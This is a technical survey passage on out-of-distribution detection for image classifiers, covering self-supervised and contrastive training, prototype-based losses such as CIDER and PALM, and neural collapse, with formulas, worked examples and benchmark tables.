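A classifier trained on labels alone may drop information that would reveal an unfamiliar image, like the hypothetical network that recognised dogs only by their heads. Self-supervised tasks encourage the network to keep more information. The correct answers come from the images themselves (for example, how far a program has rotated a picture), so these tasks need neither labels nor OOD images.

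Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrated the problem with points on a plane. The horizontal coordinate was enough to tell the two classes apart, but detecting the OOD points also required the vertical one. A network trained only on labels ignored the vertical coordinate and reached an AUROC of 67%. Adding a self-supervised task raised the AUROC to 100%.

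*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument for why a linear network loses information unrelated to the class. Let each input be $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is variation unrelated to the class. The network computes features $z = Ax$, and training penalises large weights, as it usually does. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ increases the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best $A$ has no such part. If an OOD input differs from a familiar one by a shift $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, the two have identical features, because $A\delta = 0$. Real networks lose only some of this information, because they are not linear and their training stops short of the exact optimum.

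### Predicting rotations

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a classifier to recognise rotations as well as classes. Each training image appears in four copies, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. An extra output layer, or *head*, receives the same features as the class layer and gives a probability for each of the four rotations. The joint loss is

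$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \sum_{r} \log p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x))$$

where $R_r(x)$ is the image turned by $r$ and the sum runs over the four rotations. Both terms train the layers that compute the features. Stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra, but they do not show whether the zebra is upside down. For that the network has to represent its shape.

At test time, the detector turns the new image in the same four ways and checks how well the extra head recognises each rotation. It combines the result with the class probabilities:

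$$S_{\text{rot}}(x) = \text{KL}\bigl[U \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x)\bigr] + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} \log p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x))$$

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the class probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$, so it is large for a confident prediction. The second is minus the average rotation loss. If the head gives every correct rotation a probability of 0.9, this term is −0.11, and if it gives them 0.4, −0.92. The formula printed in the paper adds the rotation loss instead of subtracting it. This is presumably a mistake, because better rotation predictions would then lower the score while more confident class predictions raised it.

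With CIFAR-10 as ID, the method raised the average AUROC over eight OOD test sets from 91.4% with the MSP to 96.2%. Three of the eight contained only noise or computer-generated blobs. The AUROC rose from 87.9% to 97.4% on textures and from 91.9% to 98.9% on house numbers, but only from 87.2% to 90.9% on CIFAR-100, the one near-OOD set. FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell only from 45.9% to 44.9%. The comparison changes both the training and the score, so it does not show how much the features improved.

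Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the idea without class labels. They treated each CIFAR-10 class in turn as ID and the other nine as OOD, and trained a network to recognise shifts of eight pixels as well as rotations. An image scored highly if the network gave high probabilities to the changes applied to it. The average AUROC over the ten classes was 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for a network trained to separate the ID class from a large collection of real outliers. Combining the geometric task with the outliers raised the average to 95.6%. On 30 ImageNet classes, again taken one at a time, the self-supervised network reached 85.7% and the network trained only on outliers reached 56.1%.

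### Telling every image from every other

Rotation prediction preserves information about shape and orientation, but an image can be unfamiliar in other ways. A more general task is to distinguish each training image from all the others, including those of the same class. Its loss, the *instance-level contrastive loss*, comes from SimCLR, a method for training image networks without labels.

The matching task starts with a batch of $N$ images and makes two random copies of each by cropping, flipping and changing the colours. The network computes a feature vector for each of the $2N$ copies. A second, small network then maps each feature vector to a shorter vector and scales it to length 1, giving $u_1, \dots, u_{2N}$. The product $u_i^\top u_k$ is the cosine of the angle between two of these vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

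The task is now a classification problem. Given copy $i$, the network must pick its partner $j$, the other copy of the same image, from the remaining $2N-1$ copies. The similarities divided by a temperature $\tau$ serve as logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$q_{ik} = \frac{e^{u_i^\top u_k/\tau}}{\sum_{m \neq i} e^{u_i^\top u_m/\tau}}$$

Cross-entropy then gives the loss for copy $i$, which training averages over the batch:

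$$\ell_i = -\log q_{ij} = -\log \frac{e^{u_i^\top u_j/\tau}}{\sum_{m \neq i} e^{u_i^\top u_m/\tau}}$$

Suppose that a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and of 0.2 and 0.1 to two other images, and that $\tau = 0.5$. The logits are 1.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and their exponentials are about 6.05, 1.49 and 1.22. The partner gets a probability of 0.69, so the loss is about 0.37. The derivative of the loss is $-(1-q_{ij})/\tau$ with respect to the partner's similarity and $q_{ik}/\tau$ with respect to any other copy's similarity, which gives −0.62 for the partner and 0.34 and 0.28 for the other two. Minimising the loss therefore moves the copy towards its partner and away from the other images, most strongly from the one it most resembles.

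The temperature determines how well the network must tell copies apart before the loss becomes small. In a batch of 512 images, each copy has one matching copy and 1,022 non-matching ones. If its similarity is 1 to the matching copy and 0 to all the others, the loss is about 4.9 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.05 at a temperature of 0.1. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) argue that a low temperature makes the loss level off before the network has learned good features. In their test with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC was 89.5% at a temperature of 0.5, 85.5% at 0.1 and 66.7% at 0.001. On the same pair of datasets, Winkens and colleagues saw only small differences between 0.1 and 2, but their detector was no better than guessing at 0.01.

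### Adding the contrastive loss to classification

Winkens and colleagues first trained their network for 1,000 epochs on the contrastive loss alone. They then trained it for another 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, or 200 on CIFAR-100, adding the classification loss at 100 times the weight of the contrastive loss. To score a new image, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and took the image's highest density under any of these distributions.

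They also used *label smoothing*, which asks the network for slightly less than full probability on the correct class, such as 0.9 instead of 1. Like LogitNorm, this removes the reward for ever larger logits. It also gathers the features of each class into a tighter cluster, which suits a Gaussian score. To separate the two changes, they trained the same network with each, with both and with neither. The AUROCs in percent, all with the Gaussian score, were:

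| Training | ID CIFAR-100, OOD CIFAR-10 | ID CIFAR-10, OOD CIFAR-100 | ID CIFAR-10, OOD house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.9 | 81.1 | 96.7 |
| With label smoothing | 74.1 | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| With contrastive loss | 72.1 | 90.9 | 98.8 |
| With both | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |

Label smoothing alone, which takes one line of code, helped about as much as 1,000 epochs of contrastive training. Adding the contrastive loss to label smoothing brought a further 4.2, 2.1 and 0.3 points. The Gaussian score also understates how well the baseline can do. For the hardest pair, with CIFAR-100 as ID, Winkens and colleagues report an AUROC of 77.1% for an ordinary classifier scored with MSP, only 1.2 points below their full method.

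Contrastive training improved most on the labels-only network when the OOD images resembled the training classes. To measure resemblance, the team trained five classifiers on the ID and OOD classes together and averaged the total probability they assigned to the ID classes for OOD images. The logarithm of this average is the *confusion log probability*. For CIFAR-10, it is −1.93 for leopards and −5.34 for oak trees, or probabilities of about 15% and 0.5%. On images with values between −5 and 0, contrastive training raised the AUROC by 18 points. It still failed on the closest cases, as the network, whose training classes included automobiles and trucks, accepted many pickup trucks and buses as familiar.

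### Detection without class labels

Sehwag and colleagues asked whether a detector needs labels at all. They trained a ResNet-50 for 500 epochs with the contrastive loss alone and treated all the training features as one cluster with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score is minus the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the centre:

$$S_{\text{SSD}}(x) = -(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

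The Mahalanobis distance measures a deviation relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. Suppose the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and an image's features differ from the mean by 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The ordinary squared distance is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, mostly from the first direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 4/4 + 0.25/0.01 = 26, of which the second direction contributes 25. The scaling matters because the directions in which CIFAR-10 features varied most were the least useful for recognising CIFAR-100 images as out-of-distribution.

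The experiments compared a contrastive network with one trained to predict rotations without labels. Over four pairs of datasets, the contrastive network had an average AUROC of 88.7% and the rotation network 80.9%. Most of the difference came from near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the contrastive network scored 69.6% and the rotation network 50.1%, which is no better than chance. An autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, scored only 2.5% with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD. This is far below chance because its scores marked house numbers as more likely to be ID than the photographs it had trained on.

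On more than half of the pairs tested, the contrastive features beat those of a network trained with labels for the same number of epochs. Both networks were scored with the Mahalanobis distance, which can put the label-trained one at a disadvantage. On the pair where SSD scored 69.6%, the label-trained network scored 55.3% with this distance, but the MSP of an ordinary classifier scored 78.0%. The contrastive network also failed on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its AUROC was 45.2%, compared with 75.5% for the label-trained network. The contrastive network is trained to tell individual pictures apart, which does not require learning where the boundary of a class lies, and that boundary seems to matter on these photographs.

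A few OOD examples can partly make up for this. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the detector five images from each class of the OOD test set, its AUROC on ImageNet-O rose to 93.3%. Because those images came from the same classes the detector then had to recognise as OOD, the figure applies only where developers know which unfamiliar images to expect.

### Rotated copies as stand-ins for outliers

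SimCLR makes randomly altered copies of a picture that keep its content, and its loss pulls their features together. Earlier research had found that treating rotated copies the same way can harm the features. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) instead treats a photograph and its three rotated versions as four different images, so the contrastive loss pushes them apart. The rotated versions stand in for outliers that resemble the training data but don't belong to it. A second loss trains a head to predict the rotation, as in the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, and CSI adds the two losses with equal weight.

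The basic score multiplies the similarity to the closest training image by the length of the vector $v(x)$ that the contrastive head computes:

$$S_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m \, \cos\bigl(v(x_m), v(x)\bigr) \cdot \lVert v(x) \rVert$$

Tack and colleagues observed that training makes this vector longer for familiar images, so its length provides information that the angle does not. The full score sums $S_{\text{con}}$ over the four rotations, comparing each rotated image with training images rotated the same way, and includes the rotation head's output for the correct rotations. It also averages over randomly augmented copies of the test image.

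In recognising one CIFAR-10 class among the other nine, plain contrastive training reached an average AUROC of 87.9%. Pulling rotated copies towards the original lowered this to 76.5%, while pushing them away raised it to 91.6%. Predicting the rotation as well raised it to 94.3%. The earlier method that predicts rotations and shifts reached 89.8% with the same architecture. When the ID set was all of CIFAR-10 without labels, CSI detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 89.2%, compared with 82.3% for the earlier method.

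CSI also has a version for labelled data, which builds on a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together. Tack and colleagues measured AUROCs against CIFAR-100 of 85.8% for cross-entropy, 88.6% for the class-based contrastive loss and 90.5% for CSI. They used the MSP as the score for all three, so the differences come from the training. Averaging CSI's predictions over the four rotations raised its AUROC to 92.2% but took four times the computation per image.

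### When rotation is a poor substitute

Rotation is useful only if a turned image looks different from an upright one. Photographs of animals and vehicles have a clear top and bottom, but a patch of gravel or woven cloth usually does not. If all four orientations are equally common in the training images, a rotation head can do no better on a new image than assign each a probability of 25%. The rotation loss is then about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, and does not indicate whether the image is familiar. CSI would also push apart images that are equally typical of the training data.

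Tack and colleagues tested this with a dataset of textures as ID and pictures of textiles as OOD. Detection was worse with rotated copies than with plain contrastive training, but better with copies that had added random noise. The same reasoning should apply to microscope slides of cells, which have no natural upright position and so still look ordinary when turned by 90°, although the experiments did not include any.

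Rotation prediction can also work poorly when the OOD images have as clear a top and bottom as the ID images. In a test with 30 ImageNet classes as ID and no labels, it detected Places365 scenes with an AUROC of 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Streets and landscapes have the sky at the top, so a network that has learned to orient photographs of objects may orient these equally well. CSI, which also compares the content of the images, reached 78.3%.

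Developers can check a transformation without OOD images before committing to it. Tack and colleagues trained a plain contrastive network and measured how well its score separated ordinary images from transformed ones. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 85.2% for rotation and 83.8% for shuffled patches, and these two also worked best in CSI. The check was less reliable for lower-scoring transformations. Masking part of the image scored 79.5% and adding noise scored 74.4%, but noise helped CSI slightly more.

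### Filling in hidden patches

*Masked-image pretraining* does not require choosing a transformation. It hides patches of each picture and trains the network to predict them. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) proposes pretraining a detector on this task, arguing that reconstruction teaches the network the actual distribution of the ID images. The paper reports the best results then known in four settings: a single ID class, several ID classes, near-OOD images, and a comparison with methods that train on a few outliers, although its own detector used none.

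Filling in a missing patch requires some knowledge of the object around it. The autoencoders that failed at detection also reconstruct images, but they can copy their input, and a plain picture of a house number is probably easy to copy. An autoencoder also uses its reconstruction error as the detection score, while masked-image pretraining produces good features for another score. However, this pretraining often draws on many more pictures than the ID dataset contains, and the extra pictures can improve detection by themselves.

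### Learning from a teacher network

Another network can also supply the additional task. Yang, Kar and colleagues did this for classifiers whose training images all come from one *domain*, such as satellite photographs or microscope images of the colon. These images share a sensor and a style, so style does not help to separate the classes. By the linear argument above, training then tends to discard information about style. As a result, a classifier trained on tissue images may have trouble recognising a photograph of a house number as out-of-distribution.

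They measured the loss of information with the *effective rank*, which estimates how many independent directions the features use. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance in direction $i$, the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Effective rank is 6 when variance is spread evenly over six directions and 1 when it all lies in a single direction. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after ordinary training on six classes of colon tissue, their effective rank was only 5.2. In six of the eight datasets tested, the effective rank was close to the number of training classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of household waste, which vary widely within each class.

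*Teacher-guided training* restores some of the missing information with the help of DINOv2, a vision network pretrained without labels on varied images. For each training image, this teacher computes a feature vector $u(x)$. The method subtracts the average vector $\mu$ and then removes the directions in which the averages of the classes differ:

$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})\,(u(x) - \mu)$$

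Here $P_{\text{cls}}$ is the projection onto those directions. If the class averages differed only in the first coordinate, for instance, $u_{\text{dom}}$ would keep all the others. What remains has more to do with style, lighting and sensor than with class. An extra head $h$ on the classifier being trained, the student, learns to predict this remainder from the student's features $z$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\bigl(1 - \cos(h(z), u_{\text{dom}}(x))\bigr)$$

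where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy and the experiments used $\lambda = 1$. Developers discard the teacher and the extra head after training, so the finished classifier needs no more computation than an ordinary one.

For each dataset, the team withheld about a third of the classes to serve as near-OOD images. The far-OOD images came from other domains and included digits, house numbers, scenes, everyday objects and chest X-rays. The student was a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights. Averaged over the eight datasets, the AUROCs in percent were:

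| Score | Other domains: ordinary | Other domains: teacher-guided | Withheld classes: ordinary | Withheld classes: teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.99 | 84.32 | 73.02 | 76.62 |
| Energy | 81.74 | 85.43 | 72.88 | 76.98 |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.44 | 92.41 | 72.18 | 72.93 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.21 | 95.57 | 72.35 | 77.57 |

Every average improved, although the MSP and energy scores did worse on some datasets, such as greyscale pictures of clothing. The effective rank also rose, from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue and from 4.5 to 47.0 on photographs of yoga poses. A contrastive loss that uses class labels did not have the same benefit. With the Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC on other domains was 85.85%, lower than with ordinary training.

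The theory behind the method describes a complete collapse, in which the features of both ID and OOD images vary only along the directions that separate the classes. The ordinary networks had not collapsed completely. Their Mahalanobis AUROC on other domains was already 91%, and OOD features usually extended further outside those directions than ID features did. Teacher-guided training therefore strengthened a weak signal that was already present.

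The teacher, DINOv2, was much better than the student at detecting images from other domains. It reached an AUROC of 99.63% using the Mahalanobis distance on its own features, so a developer who can run it alongside the classifier has less reason to retrain for far-OOD images. On withheld classes its AUROC was only 62.31%, well below the student's. The retrained student still made many mistakes on those classes, and a Mahalanobis threshold that caught 95% of the withheld images also rejected 59% of the familiar ones.

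When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, the Mahalanobis AUROC on other domains rose only from 91.36% to 91.99%. Yang, Kar and colleagues suggest that a student learns little new from a teacher with the same architecture and pretraining.

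## Training the distances between classes

A nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score rejects an image whose features lie far from those of the training images. Cross-entropy trains the classifier to place each image on the correct side of the class boundaries, but it does not train these distances directly, so a class may spread over a wide region. Other losses draw the features of each class together, and some also push the classes apart.

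Suppose the features are points on a circle, the centres of two classes are 60° apart, and 95% of each class's images lie within 25° of their centre. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images must then accept everything within 25° of a centre, which leaves a gap of only 10° between the classes. If training reduces the 25° to 10° and moves the centres 120° apart, the gap grows to 100°, and an OOD image that lands in it is much easier to reject. However, the loss is computed only on ID images, so OOD images may not land in the gap. For example, training that gathers all cats around one point may gather foxes there too.

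### Attraction within a class

The instance-level contrastive loss treats photographs of two different dogs as unrelated and pushes them apart. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used labels to correct this. In the instance-level loss, copy $i$ has to pick out one partner, and $q_{ip}$ is the probability it gives to copy $p$. With labels there are several right answers, namely the set $P(i)$ of all other copies in the batch that share its class. The *supervised contrastive loss* averages the instance-level loss over all of them:

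$$\ell_i^{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log q_{ip} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{u_i^\top u_p/\tau}}{\sum_{m \neq i} e^{u_i^\top u_m/\tau}}$$

If no other image in the batch has the same class, $P(i)$ contains only the partner and the two losses are equal.

In the earlier example, a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and of 0.2 and 0.1 to two other images, which gives probabilities of 0.69, 0.17 and 0.14 at a temperature of 0.5. If the image at 0.2 belongs to the same class, the instance-level loss still pushes it away, with a derivative of 0.34. Under the supervised loss, the derivative for a same-class copy is $(q_{ip} - 1/|P(i)|)/\tau$, which is −0.66 here, so training pulls the image closer. The derivative for the partner is +0.38, because the partner already has more than its half of the probability. The forces balance only when all copies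 of the class are equally similar to copy $i$, so the loss tends to shrink a class towards a single point.

Khosla and colleagues also tried averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. That version pulls mainly on copies that are already close, and the derivative for the same-class image in the example shrinks to −0.06. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 67.4%, compared with 78.7% for the loss above.

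They aimed to improve classification, but others soon combined the loss with distance scores. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, compared several such combinations, with CIFAR-100 as ID and five far-OOD test sets of house numbers, textures and scenes. A ResNet-34 trained with the supervised contrastive loss had an average FPR95 of 60.2% with the nearest-neighbour score and 67.2% with the Mahalanobis score. An ordinary network had 83.1% with the MSP and 70.7% with the energy score. The comparison somewhat favours the contrastive network, because it trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 200.

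### CIDER: compactness and dispersion

Ming and colleagues argued that the supervised contrastive loss leaves the classes too close together. Their method, CIDER, explicitly trains the distance between classes. As in contrastive training, a small extra network maps each image's features to a vector $u$ of length 1, which is a point on a sphere (here in 128 dimensions). Each of the $K$ classes has a *prototype* $\mu_c$, also of length 1, which represents the typical direction of its images' vectors.

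The method assumes that each class follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a round Gaussian. Its density is proportional to $e^{\mu_c^\top u/\tau}$, so it is highest at the prototype and falls off equally in all directions. If all classes are equally common and equally spread, the probability that $u$ belongs to class $c$ is a softmax over its similarities to the prototypes. Minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability gives the *compactness loss*:

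$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{u_n^\top \mu_{y_n}/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{u_n^\top \mu_c/\tau}}$$

The *dispersion loss* measures how similar the prototypes are to one another:

$$L_{\text{disp}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\left(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{\mu_i^\top \mu_j/\tau}\right)$$

CIDER minimises $L_{\text{disp}} + \lambda L_{\text{comp}}$, with $\lambda = 2$ and $\tau = 0.1$ in the main experiments. The prototypes are moving averages. As each image passes through the network, CIDER shifts the prototype of the image's class towards $u$ and rescales it to length 1. A prototype can therefore move only if the network changes where it places the images of that class.

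With two classes, the dispersion loss reduces to $\mu_1^\top\mu_2/\tau$, the cosine of the angle between the class prototypes, divided by the temperature. If the cat and dog prototypes are 60° apart and the temperature is 0.1, the loss is 0.5/0.1 = 5. It falls to 0 at 90° and to −10 when the prototypes point in opposite directions. The embedding of a fox image midway between the prototypes is 30° from each when they are 60° apart, and 90° from each when they are opposite.

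As the number of classes grows, their prototypes cannot all be kept as far apart. When all pairs of $K$ prototypes are equally far apart, the widest possible angle between them has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, which gives 96.4° for ten classes and 90.6° for a hundred.

Pushing the classes apart also means the compactness loss does less to tighten them, because that loss depends on how much closer an image is to its own prototype than to the others. Suppose two prototypes are 60° apart and an image lies between them, 20° from its own and 40° from the other. Its compactness loss is 0.16. If the other prototype moves until the two are 120° apart and the image stays 20° from its own, the loss drops almost to zero.

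On CIFAR-10, CIDER also spread the classes apart much more than it tightened each one. The average angle between prototypes was 67° with cross-entropy, 76° with the supervised contrastive loss and 88° with CIDER, close to the maximum of 96°. The average angle between a test image and its own prototype was 24.5°, 22.1° and 21.4° respectively. Yet the wider spacing hardly improved detection on this dataset. CIDER's average AUROC was 97.3%, compared with 97.2% or 97.4% for the supervised contrastive loss, depending on the detection score used.

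On CIFAR-100, CIDER did lower the average FPR95, from 60.2% to 46.9% with the nearest-neighbour score and from 67.2% to 44.4% with the Mahalanobis score. The average AUROC with the nearest-neighbour score rose only from 86.1% to 87.7%. To separate the effects of the two losses, Ming and colleagues trained the same network with each alone. The AUROCs and ID accuracies in percent were:

| Loss | House numbers | Textures | LSUN scenes | iSUN scenes | Places365 scenes | Average | ID accuracy |
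|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 91.3 | 87.2 | 85.8 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 75.2 |
| Dispersion only | 46.5 | 44.3 | 69.8 | 55.0 | 54.8 | 54.1 | 2.0 |
| Both | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 83.0 | 73.4 | 87.7 | 75.4 |

Dispersion alone is useless, because nothing ties the images to the right prototypes. Compactness alone achieves most of the result, although Ming and colleagues call dispersion the key to strong detection. Adding dispersion to compactness raises the AUROC on three test sets and lowers it on two. On Places365, the full method is slightly worse than the MSP of an ordinary network, which reached 74.2%. Results also vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points in the AUROC on Places365 over three runs of CIDER.

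### PALM: several prototypes per class

A single prototype suits a class whose images all look alike. But a class of cups may contain one group photographed from the side and another from above. Their shared prototype lies between the two groups, where there may be few images, and the compactness loss pulls both groups towards it. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found signs of this problem in a CIDER network, where some ID images had a cosine similarity of nearly zero to their own class's prototype.

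Their method, PALM, gives each class $M$ prototypes $\mu_{c,1}, \dots, \mu_{c,M}$, with $M = 6$ by default. An image attaches to the prototypes of its class with weights $w$, and the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{mix}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{n,m}^{y_n}\, e^{u_n^\top \mu_{y_n,m}/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{n,m}^{c}\, e^{u_n^\top \mu_{c,m}/\tau}}$$

This loss is the same as CIDER's compactness loss when each class has one prototype and all weights equal 1. If a class has several prototypes, training can lower the loss for an image of a cup seen from above by moving its embedding closer to the prototype for that view, without having to move it closer to the side views.

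If each image were assigned to its closest prototype, one prototype might end up with the whole class. PALM therefore computes the weights for a batch jointly, so that the images of a class spread over all its prototypes, and then drops each image's smallest weight. A second loss treats the prototypes like images in supervised contrastive training, pulling those of the same class together and pushing those of different classes apart. Pulling prototypes of the same class together partly works against the purpose of having several, since too strong a pull would merge them.

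Lu and colleagues tested PALM with the same ID set, network, training length and five test sets as CIDER. On CIFAR-100, PALM had an average FPR95 of 28.0% and an AUROC of 93.8% with the Mahalanobis score. CIDER, which they trained again, had 40.9% and 89.3% with the nearest-neighbour score. PALM had 30.2% and 92.1% with the nearest-neighbour score, so most of the gain comes from the training. Detection was worst with one prototype per class and improved as the number of prototypes grew. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are also varied, PALM's FPR95 was slightly higher than CIDER's (15.0% against 13.0%), and its AUROC was almost the same.

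### Recent work: how many prototypes, and where?

PALM uses the same number of prototypes for every class. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a trained PALM network, 55 of the 600 prototypes almost coincided with a prototype of another class. The collisions involved similar classes, such as leopards and tigers, or roses and tulips. The paper's method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes for each class before training by fitting mixtures of Gaussians to features from a pretrained DINOv2 network, with a penalty for each additional component. It also adjusts the detection score according to how tight and how isolated a class's prototypes are.

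The new prototype counts removed all collisions and lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 33.4% to 30.1%. The adjusted score lowered it further to 29.3%. In a control experiment that assigned the same counts to the wrong classes, FPR95 was 30.8%. This is only 0.7 points worse than with the right classes, and repeated runs varied by more than that. Most of the gain therefore does not depend on giving complex classes more prototypes.

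In *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) change the number of prototypes during training. Their method, PID, splits a prototype in two if its images are much more scattered than is usual for the class. Later it removes prototypes that are close to another class relative to their distance from other prototypes of their own class. On CIFAR-100 the total rose to 726 and then fell to 168, fewer than two per class on average. The average FPR95 was 25.3%, so good results do not seem to require six prototypes per class at the end of training.

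However, PID's performance depends heavily on one setting. PID splits a prototype if its images vary more than 2.0 times as much as the class average. The FPR95 rose to 36.7% with a factor of 1.9 and to 38.6% with 2.1, both worse than PALM. A developer without OOD images to tune on could easily miss the value that works.

The APEX and PID papers both list an FPR95 of 33.4% and an AUROC of 92.5% for PALM, but PALM's inventors reported 28.0% and 93.8%. APEX beats the weaker figures but not the original ones, and PID's AUROC of 93.9% is almost the same as PALM's original 93.8%. Progress since PALM is thus smaller than either paper suggests. Gains were also smaller on larger photographs. For a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 100 ImageNet classes, the APEX paper reports average AUROCs of 92.7% with the supervised contrastive loss, 93.1% with CIDER, 93.6% with PALM and 94.3% with APEX.

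*Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) arranges the classes according to a hierarchy, so that cats are closer to dogs than to trucks, whereas CIDER pushes all classes apart alike. It uses hyperbolic space, a curved space where room grows quickly with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. The paper reports that using hyperbolic space, preserving distances in the hierarchy and balancing its branches all improved detection.

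### Can a class be too tight?

Making classes compact may discard useful detail. To map all cats to one point, a network has to ignore the ways cats differ, such as coat, build and ear shape. Some of that detail may be what distinguishes a fox from a cat. If so, very tight classes should make far-OOD images, which lack the features of any class, easier to detect, but near-OOD images, which share most of a class's features, harder to detect.

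Even in ordinary classifiers, the features of each class tend to cluster tightly late in training, a phenomenon called *neural collapse*. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) list its four properties in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. The features of each class gather around their mean, the class means move as far apart as possible at equal angles, the weights of the final layer align with those means, and the classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean. CIDER's two losses push features towards much the same arrangement.

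If collapse were complete, every training image of a class would have the same features. The nearest-neighbour score would then measure the distance to the closest class mean, and the Mahalanobis distance would be undefined, because it divides by the variance within classes, which would be zero. Real networks keep some variance, and CIDER and PALM leave room for more because their losses act on the output of the small extra network, while the scores use the features that enter it.

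Harun and colleagues present evidence that tighter classes help OOD detection. They trained a VGG17 (an older convolutional network) on 100 ImageNet classes and compared its layers. Layers with stronger collapse detected OOD images better, with a correlation of 0.77, but were worse starting points for learning new classes. They then built a network with a loss term that discourages collapse in the early part by keeping neighbouring features apart, and fixed weights that encourage collapse in the later part. The later part had an average FPR95 of 65.1% over eight OOD sets, against 87.6% for the early part and 94.9% for an ordinary VGG17.

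These results do not isolate collapse as the cause, because later layers are more collapsed but also differ in what they have learned. In a better comparison, replacing the fixed weights with trainable ones weakened the collapse and raised FPR95 to 74.0%. However, fixing the weights in one layer instead of two collapsed the features slightly more but gave an FPR95 of 87.4%. In a small vision transformer, the full method lowered FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% even though the classes became less tightly clustered. All these figures use the energy score and are averages that do not separate near-OOD from far-OOD images, so they do not show how a distance score performs on near-OOD images.

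PALM's results on the OpenOOD test sets do separate the two. Lu and colleagues report these AUROCs in percent:

| Training and score | CIFAR-10: near-OOD | CIFAR-10: far-OOD | CIFAR-100: near-OOD | CIFAR-100: far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| Cross-entropy, nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 92.96 | 80.18 | 82.40 |
| PALM | 92.96 | 98.09 | 76.89 | 92.97 |

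The CIFAR-100 results fit the objection. PALM gains more than ten points on far-OOD images but loses more than three on near-OOD images, where CIDER also falls below the MSP. The choice of score is unlikely to explain this loss, because the nearest-neighbour score does about as well as the MSP on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, however, PALM improves near-OOD detection too. Lost detail alone should hurt CIFAR-10 at least as much, because a network can discard more detail when it separates ten classes than when it separates a hundred. Crowding may also matter, because a hundred classes leave fewer empty directions in feature space for an unfamiliar animal or vehicle, and many of those classes resemble it.

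In a direct test with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the MSP of an ordinary network had an AUROC of 76.3%, compared with 75.9% for the supervised contrastive loss with the nearest-neighbour score, 73.3% for CIDER and 72.3% for PALM. PID, which had the best far-OOD average, had the lowest AUROC in this test, 67.7%. The energy score on an ordinary network also did poorly, at 70.5%.

The PALM and PID papers nevertheless report improved near-OOD averages, because those averages include other test sets. PALM's AUROC was 95.0% on one set of shrunken ImageNet pictures and 82.5% on another that was prepared differently. Since both sets come from ImageNet, the higher figure is probably due partly to traces left by the shrinking.

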